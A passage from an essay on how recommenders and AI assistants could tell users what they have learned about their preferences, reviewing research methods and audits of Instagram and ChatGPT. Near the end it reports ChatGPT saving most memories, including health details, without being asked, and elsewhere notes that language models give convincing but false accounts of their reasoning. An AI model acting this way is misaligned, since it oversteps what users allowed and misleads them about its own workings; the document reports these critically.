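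Sanneman and Shah recognise that showing everything may not be best. A full list of weights may be too long to take in, or its features may mean nothing to a person. Someone may also understand every weight and still be unable to predict what the robot will do. They suggest showing only the most important features, grouping features into broader concepts, or demonstrating the behaviour that follows. For our viewer, a demonstration might be a preview of tomorrow's midnight feed. The 2021 paper proposed an experiment to compare such methods but reported no results. Sanneman's later experiments suggested that more direct and complete information also meant more work for the user. Grouping features was a promising compromise, provided the concepts suited the task and the person.

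The claim that the user knows best is weaker for a video feed than for a dishwasher. Sanneman and Shah describe a setting in which the human knows the true reward function and the machine doesn't. But a viewer might sincerely delete "gossip" from her profile on Sunday and just as sincerely restore it on Monday night. *Value Alignment Verification (2020)* addresses a milder difficulty, where people have only implicit access to their values, meaning they can say which of two outcomes is better but can't write down the weights. The paper looks at ways to build a test for the machine from such comparisons. This could help someone who can't put her preferences into words, but it would not help much if her answers depended on the hour, because the method assumes that a single reward function underlies them.

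The system may also fail to change in response to a correction. Yuan and colleagues (2022) observed that in existing systems that explain a robot's decisions, users' input affects the explanations but rarely the decisions. If our viewer deletes "gossip" and the platform goes on ranking by watch time, she has corrected only the label. The argument from error correction therefore supports a duty to answer only if the platform also acts on the user's corrections.

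### Publicity

A platform that takes considered preferences seriously might put language lessons at the top of our viewer's midnight feed, overriding her momentary preference. The philosopher John Rawls formulated a publicity principle that bears on such cases. In the version that Thaler and Sunstein adopted in *Nudge* (2008), it forbids a government to choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens.

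1. Nobody should steer people in a way that they would be unwilling to defend openly to those people.
2. A feed that serves considered preferences steers the viewer away from what she would choose on the spot. (Empirical)

Therefore the platform should be willing to say that it does this.

The same reasoning applies to a feed full of gossip, which overrides what the viewer asked for when she tapped "not interested". Her preferences conflict, so any ranking of the feed will go against at least one of them. A platform therefore can't avoid the principle by claiming that it only gives people what they want.

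A company could object that Rawls and *Nudge* dealt with governments, whose citizens cannot easily leave. Sunstein defines nudges as private or public initiatives, but that definition alone doesn't give a company a government's duties. The comparison between companies and governments is stronger for a platform that people would find hard to leave.

The principle is also limited because it requires only a willingness to defend the policy. A clear help page would satisfy it, so it supports publishing the policy more than notifying users. Thaler and Sunstein never specify what kind of transparency they require, which Ivanković and Engelen list as one of three reasons why critics remain unconvinced. Critics also argue that manipulation can be wrong even when it is open, and that a nudge may stop working once people know about it.

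Ivanković and Engelen respond to the worry that disclosure would make nudges useless. If a nudge weakens once people know about it, they have probably recognised that it goes against their own goals, and the weakening is a good thing. If it works as well as before, then either people approve of its aim or they find it hard to resist even when they know about it, which is a concern. This argument works well for a person with settled goals, but our viewer may scroll past the lessons in irritation at midnight and regret it on Sunday. Her irritation shows only that the lessons conflicted with some of her goals. It may be best to tell her on Sunday, when she can agree in advance to what the feed will do at night.

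### Why naming the version takes a side

All these arguments assume that the platform can say neutrally which version of a preference its model captures. Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, gives reason to doubt this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, which lists six things an AI system could try to follow and finds a difficulty with each. The examples in the middle column are invented.

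| What the system follows | Our viewer's feed at midnight | Gabriel's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No repeats of the exact clips she marked | The system may take her too literally |
| Expressed intentions | Less gossip of every kind, which is what she meant | People can intend things that are misguided or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Gossip | People choose things that harm them, and those with few opportunities learn to want less |
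| Informed preferences | Whatever she would want if she were rational and well informed | Someone has to correct the observed preferences, and informed people can still want harmful things |
| Interests | Perhaps a blank screen, because she needs sleep | What is good for her does not settle what is fair to others |
| Values | Whatever she or her society believes it ought to show | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

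The momentary version corresponds to revealed preferences, and the considered version is close to informed preferences. The expressed version covers both instructions and intentions, which can lead to different feeds. None of the four versions covers interests or values, so even letting viewers choose from a list of them would leave out options that some people think matter most.

Gabriel argues that facts about what people choose cannot by themselves settle what a system ought to do, because people can choose badly. The decision to train on watch time is therefore partly a value judgement, and so is the choice of words for describing what the model learned. "What you really want" favours what the viewer wants on Sunday, while "what you like" favours what she chooses at midnight. Even "momentary preference" makes the midnight choice sound less important. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants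 (2024)* reports an emerging consensus among researchers that revealed preferences are not a sufficient guide, but the viewer doesn't have to agree that her clicks matter less.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds the same ambiguity in the word "preference". It can mean that a person tends to choose something over the alternatives, likes it, or judges it better all things considered. The paper argues that when a person's preferences conflict or change, the preferences alone don't determine which ones a system should follow, so the designer needs another standard.

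Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the usual description of how companies train chatbots. Hired raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these judgements show whether the answer meets a standard, not what the raters would want as users. Ouyang and colleagues had described the same kind of data as their labelers' stated preferences. A company that tells users its chatbot "reflects human preferences" is therefore choosing a contested interpretation. It would be safer to say "Our raters judged answers like this more helpful."

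Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't claim certainty about what a person wants, avoids carrying her preferences from one context to another without good reason, and helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It might ask our viewer, "You often watch gossip at night, but you've asked for less of it. Which should I go by?" She then makes the value judgement, though not entirely on her own, because the designer still decides whether to ask at midnight or on Sunday.

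A platform can state what it measures without saying whether that is what the viewer truly prefers. For example, it can tell users, "We rank clips by how long we expect you to watch." The value judgement therefore does not justify telling users nothing.

### When there may be no preference to report

1. A report of someone's preference can be true only if she has that preference before the report.
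2. People often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and the way of asking affects the result. (Empirical)

Therefore many labels have no fact to match, and a platform can't have a duty to report one.

Experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic support the empirical premise. Many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a small chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who draw on this tradition, suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as whether a clip is funny or restful, then weighs these standards against each other, and finally decides. Sometimes the weighing gives no answer, and she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good, but a system that scores every clip on a single scale will still rank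 them for her.

This is a serious objection to the label "You like celebrity gossip", but a weaker one to a statement about the model, because the platform trains its model to predict watch time whether or not the viewer has any settled preference. If her answer depends on how someone asks, she also has more reason to want to know how the platform got its answer, which in this case was by measuring how long she watched at midnight.

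A system could also collect more than a ranking. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them? (2024)* finds Gabriel's definition of values too vague to put into practice, and defines them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Researchers can ask people to describe choices they made according to their values and to say which values those were. Our viewer might say that she picks language lessons because she wants to talk to her grandmother. This gives the platform a reason she can recognise and revise, although she may have constructed that reason on the spot too.

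### Labels that claim too much

1. A label short enough for users to read will often be broader than the evidence behind it. (Empirical)
2. A false description of a person can be worse than no description.

Therefore a platform should sometimes say nothing about what it has inferred.

Telling a user about an inference carries different risks from using it to rank her feed, so evidence good enough for ranking may not be good enough to mention, even though the platform already acts on it. If the platform wrongly guesses that a viewer likes football, she scrolls past one dull clip. If it tells her "You are a football fan", she may find the claim puzzling or insulting, and if labels can change what people want, she may even start to live up to it. Most of this danger comes from the broad wording, so it is a better reason to prefer narrow statements with the evidence attached, such as "You watched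 three football clips to the end last week", than to say nothing.

### What telling can cost

The argument from overload assumes that users have limited attention and that each extra notice draws attention away from the others. If both are true, a platform that notifies users about everything may leave them less well informed. Mei and colleagues warn that too much disclosure can overwhelm people and lower their trust. This is a strong objection to frequent notices, but it hardly applies to a help page or an answer to a question. It is a reason to save notices for facts that would change what a user does, such as that a button doesn't work as its label implies or that ranking is now based on watch time instead of ratings.

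Disclosure can also expose people. A profile page that lists "divorce advice" or an illness is readable by anyone who picks up the phone, including the user's spouse. The feed may reveal the same thing, but a written label is easier to understand and harder to dismiss as chance. Showing the label only when a user asks and has confirmed her identity is safer than displaying it unprompted. If even that would be dangerous, the platform should reconsider whether it needs the inference at all. Wachter and Mittelstadt would have it answer that question before drawing the inference. Detailed accounts of how a system works can also help attackers, as Mei and colleagues point out, although a statement like "we predict watch time" would help them very little.

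Finally, a company may use disclosure to shift responsibility to users. Once it has displayed a notice, it can say that they knew what the feed was for and kept scrolling. Disclosure may still be right, but it isn't enough. If most users say in the company's own surveys that they wish they had stopped half an hour earlier, the company has a reason to change the feed, even if it has told them what the feed is for.

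## How a learned model is turned into a statement a user can read

The platform's model represents the viewer as an embedding, a list of unlabelled numbers. To tell her what the model has learned about her, the platform has to turn those numbers into a few sentences she can read. A language model can write a convincing description of her in seconds, but that description may have nothing to do with what determines her feed.

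### Three tests of a faithful description

Developers can check in three ways whether a description matches what drives the model's outputs:

- **Prediction test.** People who read the description can predict what the model will do in cases they haven't seen.
- **Edit test.** Changing the description changes the outputs it should change and no others.
- **Stability test.** Writing the description again from the same data gives a statement with the same meaning.

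Suppose the viewer's profile reads "You like celebrity gossip and recipes, quite like football and dislike language lessons", and she deletes "celebrity gossip". The invented scores below show four possible results.

| Clip | Before | Nothing changes | Everything drops | Gossip drops | Gossip and football drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
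| Football | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Language lessons | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| **Top of her feed** | Gossip | Gossip | Gossip | Recipes | Recipes |

The profile passes the edit test only if the gossip score drops and the other scores don't change. If every score drops by the same amount, the viewer sees the clips in the same order as before, but a developer who checks only whether the edit had an effect will conclude that the profile works. If the football score drops too, perhaps because many football clips are about players' marriages, the viewer sees less football, which she didn't ask for.

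A profile that passes this test may still rest only on watch time. To check a statement such as "We rank clips by how long we expect you to watch", someone has to find clips that other versions of the statement would rank differently, and see where the feed puts them. Examples are clips that a user watches to the end despite having marked similar ones "not interested".

The wording should stay the same from run to run when the data hasn't changed, because people react to wording. If the system writes "celebrity gossip" on one run and "entertainment news" on the next, a user may delete the first phrase and keep the second, although both describe the same data.

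### Profiles that the recommender takes as input

The surest way to connect a description to the outputs is to make the recommender work from the description. Balog and colleagues did this by using the same tag weights to score films and to fill in sentence templates. A user with a weight of −0.3 for science fiction and 0.8 for the pair "science fiction and space exploration" reads "You don't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration." She can change a weight to 1 or −1, or remove it, and her recommendations change immediately. But an edit can also affect films she didn't mean it to. If the system adds up a film's weights and she sets science fiction to −1, a science fiction film about space exploration falls from 0.5 to −0.2, though she said nothing about space.

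Radlinski and colleagues wanted recommenders to work from free text instead of templates. They set a maximum length for the summary, because a longer one can hold more of a person's tastes but takes more effort to check. They also wanted users to be able to add aspirations. Our viewer could add "I want to learn Italian", which nothing in her history suggests. Her profile would then mix lines inferred from her behaviour with lines she wrote herself, and a reader couldn't tell them apart unless the system marked the source of each.

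Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built a system along these lines called User Profile Recommendation. It works in four steps:

1. Software picks out a keyword from each of a person's reviews, such as "pool" in a hotel review that praises the swimming pool.
2. Each keyword gets a score that multiplies how strongly the person's ratings lean one way, how often the keyword comes up and how statistically reliable the pattern is.
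3. A language model receives reviews for the five top keywords and writes a short profile.
4. GPT-2, a small language model, learns to predict the person's star rating for an item from the profile and the item's title.

On Amazon film reviews, the system's typical error was 0.94 stars, compared with 0.93 for matrix factorisation, a standard method that represents users as embeddings. Using readable profiles therefore seemed to barely reduce accuracy.

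Two years later, *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) confirmed the accuracy figures but found that editing the profiles did almost nothing either. It replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime thrillers and had the model rate 330 films under each profile, 110 each from romance, action and crime. Ratings rose by about 0.07 stars across all three genres. Crime films gained slightly more than romances (0.086 against 0.059), but the difference was well within chance. Crime's share of the top 50 films rose only from 28% to 30%. This matches the "everything drops" column of the viewer's table, except that the ratings rose.

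The text might have been too weak a signal, so the researchers also changed the model's internal numbers directly. A classifier that used those numbers to estimate the user's favourite genre went from giving crime a 6% probability to giving it 100%, but crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330.

Mamie and van den Bergh trace the failure to what the model was trained to predict. Its ratings come close to a simple sum:

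predicted rating = user's offset + film's offset

The user's offset reflects how generously she rates films in general, and the film's offset reflects how well people rate that film. When the model compares two films for the same user, her offset cancels out, so a model that followed this formula exactly would rank films identically for everyone, and no edit to a profile could change the order. The real model follows the formula only approximately. Across a grid of 25 profiles and 24 films, the match between profile and film accounted for 4% of the variation in predicted ratings when the model received only titles, and 16% when it also received descriptions.

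Training did little to teach the model more than this because the data covered only films that people had chosen to watch and review. It had no examples of a crime fan paired with a romance she would have skipped. When the model ranked a film that a user had liked against 99 others she had never rated, the liked film landed on average at the 54th percentile when the model was given titles and the 51st when it was given descriptions, where 50 is chance. A list of the most popular films placed it at the 70th, and a conventional recommender trained to rank placed it at the 81st. The original evaluation missed this weakness because it only tested how well the model ordered films that each user had already chosen.

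The editing experiment used three hand-written profiles and a small, old language model. Mamie and van den Bergh suggest fixing the problem by retraining the system to rank, but nobody has done so yet. They still conclude that users can steer the system by editing their profiles, which is hard to reconcile with their results.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design in which edits did work. A model that can process pictures, sound and video describes each film trailer, song or item of clothing without receiving its title or maker. A language model then merges the descriptions of a user's items into a profile, which the system converts into an embedding. Training moves this embedding towards the one that an ordinary collaborative recommender has for the same person and away from those of other people. The profile therefore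 has to include what distinguishes one person's taste from another's, which training on star ratings did not require.

To test the result, the researchers had a language model either remove every reference to a genre from a profile or add a single mention of one. They then compared the genre's share of the top 20 films before and after the edit. With all seven collaborative recommenders they tried, removing the references lowered the share and adding a mention generally raised it, though the share barely changed for some genres. Drama's share was hard to change because the genre covers about half of the 11,355 films and overlaps with other genres.

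This is good evidence that an edit changes the right outputs, which is half of the edit test. The evidence for the other half, that nothing else changes, is weaker. Two language models judged that over 98% of edits to clothing profiles left the other preferences in the text intact, but that figure is about the profiles, not the recommendations. Removing "horror" from a profile could leave every word about comedy in place and still change which comedies the system recommends.

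Negative statements were less reliable. When the researchers changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", horror films dropped consistently only in a version of the system trained on profiles that included dislikes. A system trained only on likes may treat any mention of a genre as a reason to recommend it. If our viewer writes "no more celebrity gossip", she could therefore have less control than if she deleted any mention of gossip, with no warning on the page that this might happen.

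The profiles also reduce accuracy. On a standard measure of ranking quality, one of the collaborative recommenders fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for films but from 0.45 to 0.33 for songs when it used the text profiles. For users with a history, the system can instead use an embedding of that history, which gives better recommendations. A platform that did this would be showing users a profile that didn't determine what it recommended to them.

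### Explanations written after the fact

Many systems rank items first and then produce a reason, which Balog and colleagues call a justification. This reason need not reflect how the system ranked the items. Much of the work on improving such explanations has focused on factual accuracy, for example by stopping a language model from crediting a film to the wrong director.

*Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang and Liu, 2026) identifies an error that fact-checking misses. A viewer who watches warm, light-hearted films is recommended a prison drama that also has themes of hope and redemption. The explanation praises the film's realistic depiction of suffering. This description is accurate, and she may well enjoy the film, but she has spent years avoiding films that depict suffering realistically.

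Wang and Liu extract the features that an explanation mentions and check them for two kinds of error. A feature is a factual error if the item doesn't have it. It is inconsistent with the user's preferences if it neither appears in the user's past positive reviews nor is close in meaning to a feature that does. One existing system, which looks up facts in a database before writing, had a factual error rate of 11% for books, and 46% of the features it mentioned were inconsistent with the user's preferences. On Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, the rates were 19% and 55%. Wang and Liu's own method, PURE, looks for chains of facts that connect a new item to things the user liked before, discards generic chains, and passes the rest to a language model. Its rates were 10% and 17% for books, and 7% and 12% on Yelp.

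These explanations fit the user better, but that doesn't make them more accurate about the model. Our viewer's feed might offer her an interview with an actress because the model predicts she will watch it to the end. "Recommended because you enjoy stories about families" could be true of the interview and consistent with everything she has ever liked. It would do well on both measures but still be false as an explanation of the ranking. The accurate explanation, "People who open this rarely stop", might do badly because it names nothing she values. In Wang and Liu's study, people preferred PURE's explanations to those of two other systems in 52% to 65% of comparisons, so fitting explanations to the user could make a system more persuasive without making it any more faithful to the model.

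### Propositions with confidence scores

An assistant can also build its model of a person out of sentences from the start. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that takes in screenshots, emails and other traces of someone's computer use. A language model writes a proposition about the user, a reason for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. A wedding invitation on the screen might produce "User is invited to a friend's wedding" at 1.0 and "User needs to buy or rent a suit" at 0.4. When new evidence arrives, the system searches for related propositions and has the language model revise them. An assistant then uses the propositions to make suggestions, and the user can edit, delete or add propositions.

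The researchers tested the propositions with 18 people, who each supplied 200 emails and judged a sample of the resulting propositions. They rated about 76% as true, including all of those with the highest confidence. In a second test, the software observed the screens of five people for five days, and 79% of its propositions were true.

To judge the confidence scores, the researchers used the Brier score:

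Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. A true proposition with a confidence of 0.4 adds 0.36 (0.6 squared) to the sum. The system scored 0.17 on emails and 0.28 on screens. Shaikh and colleagues call it well calibrated on both, which is generous, because giving every email proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, and giving every screen proposition 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than the system did. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true propositions. This is safer than overconfidence, but it means a user who reads "40% sure" on her profile shouldn't take the number literally. The system also made some confident mistakes. One participant found a proposition with fairly high confidence that the system had drawn from a phishing email.

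Participants could tell whether a proposition was true of them, but the tests didn't cover whether editing a proposition changed the assistant's suggestions in the right way. Here too, a proposition can be true without being faithful. For example, "You are unhappy with your job" may be correct but have no effect on what the assistant does.

The paper's example of a revision shows how easily a description of what a user does can become a claim about what he would prefer to do. The software first noted that Shaikh periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After he sent some recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it revised this to say that he was regularly distracted by them, with a confidence of 10. Unlike "viewed", which only describes behaviour, "distracted" implies that he would rather have been working. The second observation was further evidence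 of the behaviour, but not of what he would endorse on reflection. The system keeps the observations and reasoning behind each proposition, so a user who opened them could see that the judgement had come from the software.

### Reading a chatbot's internal picture of its user

A chatbot may adjust its answers to a user's apparent age or education without writing any notes about them. Asking it how it reached an answer is unreliable, because language models often give convincing but false explanations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead examined the internal workings of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

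They began with 13,900 invented conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. As Llama 2 processes a conversation, each of its layers produces 5,120 numbers. For every category, the researchers trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability:

probability that the user is an older adult = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

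The x's are the model's internal numbers, the w's are the weights, and σ turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. The best probes identified the right category in 94% to 98% of conversations they hadn't been trained on, though those conversations were role-played too.

A probe can find information that a model holds but never uses. In Mamie and van den Bergh's recommender, for example, changing what their classifier detected did not change the rankings. To test whether their model used what their probes found, Chen and colleagues pushed its internal numbers towards one category or its opposite while it answered 30 questions per attribute, then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the right category. When the edits used a second set of probes, designed for control, GPT-4 succeeded on 93% to 100% of questions. The probes that were slightly better at reading the attributes were worse at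 changing the answers, with success rates between 80% and 93%, so the most accurate probe is not necessarily the one closest to what drives the model's behaviour.

Some of the effects would have been hard to predict. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that no direct flights existed. The test shows that the answers changed in the intended direction, but GPT-4 could match an answer to "low status" even if half of the answer's other content had also changed.

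The researchers used the probes to build a dashboard called TalkTuner, which displays the four attributes beside the chat, each with a percentage that updates as the conversation goes on. Users can fix an attribute at a value they choose and have the chatbot answer again. In a study with 19 people, participants liked seeing the chatbot's model of them. It helped them expose biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. Nearly all were students or researchers, mostly with a technical background, so the study provides little evidence of how other people would cope with the display. Participants' sense of control is also weaker evidence than the tests on the chatbot's answers that the display describes the model faithfully.

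TalkTuner displays a chatbot's assumptions about who the user is. Extending it to preferences would require labelled examples of, say, users who want blunt criticism, and the choice of labels would determine which kind of preference the dashboard displayed. If researchers labelled users by what they asked for, the probe would be trained to detect expressed preferences, and if they used later ratings, it might detect something closer to considered ones. Faults in the examples also carry over to the probe. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary gender category because it was confused with sexual orientation in their data and in the resulting probes.

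### Robots that teach by example

A system can describe a learned model through example behavior instead of words. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang, Held and colleagues studied how a self-driving car could show passengers how it trades safety against speed. A lane change on an empty road doesn't show this trade-off, because a cautious car and an aggressive one would do the same thing. A lane change near another car does, because a cautious car brakes and merges behind the other car while an aggressive one cuts in front.

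The method treats the passenger as someone who starts with several guesses about the car's objective and updates them after each example. The car chooses the examples that should make her most confident of its true objective. Real people can't work out exactly which manoeuvre is best for each objective, so the researchers tried several models of how a person might reason approximately. In a user study, people predicted the car's behaviour in new situations significantly better after seeing examples chosen using one of these models than after seeing examples chosen for a perfect reasoner. The other approximate models did no better than the perfect one. Results were best when the examples also covered every strategy the car might use, since people who see only aggressive merges don't learn when the car will brake.

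This is the prediction test turned into a teaching method, and it could show our viewer which version her feed follows. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the feed follows her watch time or her "not interested" taps. A preview with a recipe at the top tells her nothing, because she watches recipes and has never marked one. A preview that puts gossip first is informative. If this would happen 90% of the time under watch time and 10% of the time under her taps, then:

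probability that the feed follows watch time = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

One well-chosen example has taken her from 50% to 90%. The platform would have to choose the example honestly, because a preview showing only recipes would be accurate but leave her at 50%.

Sanneman and Shah also set out ways to assess what people learn from an explanation of a robot's reward function. Their later work suggests that this takes more than one measure. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research in the area, reports that they used a statistical technique to find the factors underlying many measurements. They found two, which they labelled feature alignment and policy alignment. These seem to correspond to agreeing on what matters and agreeing on what to do. For example, a viewer who has read that her feed "values watch time" may still not predict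 that it will show her an hour of gossip.

### Topics and versions

Öncel and colleagues mention that Instagram lets people adjust the interests behind their video recommendations. Most of the methods above produce something similar in better prose, but some could also state the version more easily than others.

| Method | What the user gets | Could it state the version? |
|---|---|---|
| Tag templates | Topics she likes and dislikes | Yes, if each sentence named the signal behind the weight |
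| Text profiles | A paragraph about her tastes | Only if the system marked which lines came from behaviour and which she wrote |
| Explanations after the fact | A reason for one item | Not reliably, because the reason need not come from the ranking |
| Propositions with confidence scores | Claims about her, with the observations behind them | Yes, if the wording stayed close to the observations |
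| Dashboard | Attributes with percentages | Only with probes trained on examples of each version |
| Example behaviour | A sample of what the system does | Yes, if the examples were cases where the versions conflict |

The platform could also tell users what the model predicts without using these methods. Its engineers chose what the model predicts, so they can write the statement themselves and use the same one for every user. They need to word it carefully. For User Profile Recommendation, "We predict how many stars you would give this film if you had already chosen to watch it" is more exact than the obvious label, "We predict how many stars you would give this film." The extra words give a user some idea of why adding "crime thrillers" to her profile doesn't bring her more of them.

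## What deployed systems tell their users

Several companies now show users part of what their systems have learned about them. Instagram lists a user's interests, and ChatGPT offers a summary of its memory. Most of these pages show what the system has inferred, the third level of disclosure, but not which version of a preference it captures or how uncertain its inferences are.

| What a user can look at | 1. A model exists | 2. Data used | 3. What it has inferred | 4. Which version it captures | 5. How sure it is |
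|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Your Algorithm page | Yes | In general terms | A list of topics | No | No |
| Meta's web pages on Instagram's ranking | Yes | Yes, with many examples | No | Partly: predictions without their weights | No |
| ChatGPT's memory pages | Yes | Yes | A summary that omits some details | No | No |
| Claude's memory page | Yes | In general terms | A list of entries | No | No |
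| Gemini's memory settings | Yes | In general terms | Nothing, in a 2026 audit | No | No |
| Published rules for chatbots | Partly | Very little | Nothing about individuals | The company's aims only | No |
| Facebook's ad interests page, 2018 | Yes | Partly | A list of interests and traits | No | No |
| TikTok's "why this video" | Yes | Reasons for one video | No | No | No |

### Instagram's list of topics

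Instagram launched Your Algorithm in December 2025 for Reels, its short videos. It extended the feature to Explore, the tab for discovering new posts, in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes an AI-written summary of the topics behind a user's recommendations. Users can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one. Each change applies to Reels, Explore and the main feed. Some posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that names the listed interest that led to the recommendation.

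Instagram fills the first version of the list from what the user does in the app, according to Social Media Today. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the method in a June 2026 essay, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. Instagram's ranking systems represent posts as embeddings, and a language model can now give a cluster of similar posts a name that people understand, such as "men's fashion". The name describes the posts but doesn't explain why the user watched them.

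Mosseri is more candid about this in his essay than Instagram is in the feature. He writes that recommendations have displaced the accounts people chose to follow, and that the system learns from what people tap, watch and share but gives them little chance to say what they want. This is the gap between momentary and expressed preferences, yet Your Algorithm puts both in one list. Our viewer might find "celebrity gossip", which Instagram inferred from her midnight viewing, next to "language lessons", which she typed in on Sunday. Instagram's description doesn't mention any mark that distinguishes them.

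Instagram introduces its list of topics as what it "thinks you care about most", a claim that watch time alone can't support. The page itself uses a more modest phrase, describing the summary as what a user has "been into lately" (Deseret News, 2025). Instagram also invites people to share the list with their followers, as if it described who they are.

Users who want to know what the system predicts have to look elsewhere, on web pages called system cards published by Instagram's owner, Meta. The card *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how Explore gathers up to 1,500 posts and videos, narrows them to 100 by comparing their features with the user's, and ranks those by how likely she is to engage with them, for example by liking or saving. The card lists more than 30 predictions, with some repeats, including whether she will watch over 95% of a video and whether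 she will tap "not interested". None is about whether she will later be glad she watched, but Meta says the list includes only some of the significant predictions.

The card also omits the weights, which can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a system scored each clip by adding the chance that our viewer finishes it to the chance that she saves it, then subtracting the chance that she taps "not interested". The numbers below are invented.

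| Clip | Finishes it | Saves it | Taps "not interested" | Score if the tap counts once | Score if the tap counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Language lesson | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The user gets gossip under the first weighting and the lesson under the second, but Meta could publish the same card for both. She can learn from the card that the system uses her taps, but not how much they count.

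Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* covers suggested posts in the main feed and has the same gap. The system predicts, among other things, how long someone will stay in Reels after opening a reel and whether they would click "Interested" if asked, so the ranking mixes momentary and expressed preferences in unknown proportions. Meta writes that the system ranks posts higher when it predicts they will provide more "value", but doesn't explain whether value means anything beyond engagement. Meta updated this card 19 days after Your Algorithm reached the main feed, but the card's list of controls doesn't include the feature.

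Meta is clearer about a control on Threads, its text-based app. *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) invites people to write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. Meta presents this as a way to say what matters "in the moment", and the request lasts three days. Users therefore know that the adjustment comes from their own words and when it will end. The three-day limit suits a temporary interest, such as a basketball game, better than a lasting one, such as learning Italian.

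Instagram may soon make Your Algorithm easier to find. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that Mosseri has shown prototypes that open it from a pull-down gesture in the feed or a prompt on a Reel. This would show the list to people who never thought to look for it, but it would still be a list of topics.

### What assistants remember

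ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of separate "saved memories". In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that goes through past chats in the background and keeps revising what it remembers. The announcement, *Dreaming*, distinguishes instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal preferences ("I'm vegetarian") and implicit preferences, such as a San Francisco-area resident's wish for local suggestions. Users see a summary that, according to The Decoder, sorts memories into categories like work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI doesn't mention a label showing which of the three kinds an entry belongs to, or a confidence score like those in Shaikh and colleagues' experimental software.

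OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A "Sources" list under some answers shows the chats, files or emails that contributed, but it may not show every factor.

Users can correct the summary or select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT bring up a detail less often but doesn't delete it. To remove the detail, they may have to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared it and any copies in files or connected apps. Where OpenAI offers the option, they can also switch back to the older list of saved memories, which gives them separate items to check but doesn't update automatically.

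The older list also had problems. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied data that 80 ChatGPT users had requested under European data protection law and donated for research. The data contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users. Only 4% were saved after a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "note that", so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% without being asked. The true share may be somewhat lower than 96%, because the search would have missed a request like "use metric units from now on".

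About half of the memories (52%) described the user's state of mind, and 73% of those recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. Roughly 38% of all the memories were therefore claims about what the user wanted. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana," turning a request for one task into a lasting preference. The inference is plausible, but the user could have been choosing a present for someone else.

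Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. However, they define grounding by how many of a memory's words appear somewhere in the user's history, and a long history will contain most common words. In a stricter check of whether each memory followed from the conversations, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories directly or in other words, that ChatGPT had inferred another 14%, and that 9% had weak support or none. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

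OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless asked, but 35% of participants had health details in memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversation logs from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, gives an example modelled on its data in which ChatGPT saves a user's age, occupation and cognitive symptom without being asked. OpenAI's help page now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it.

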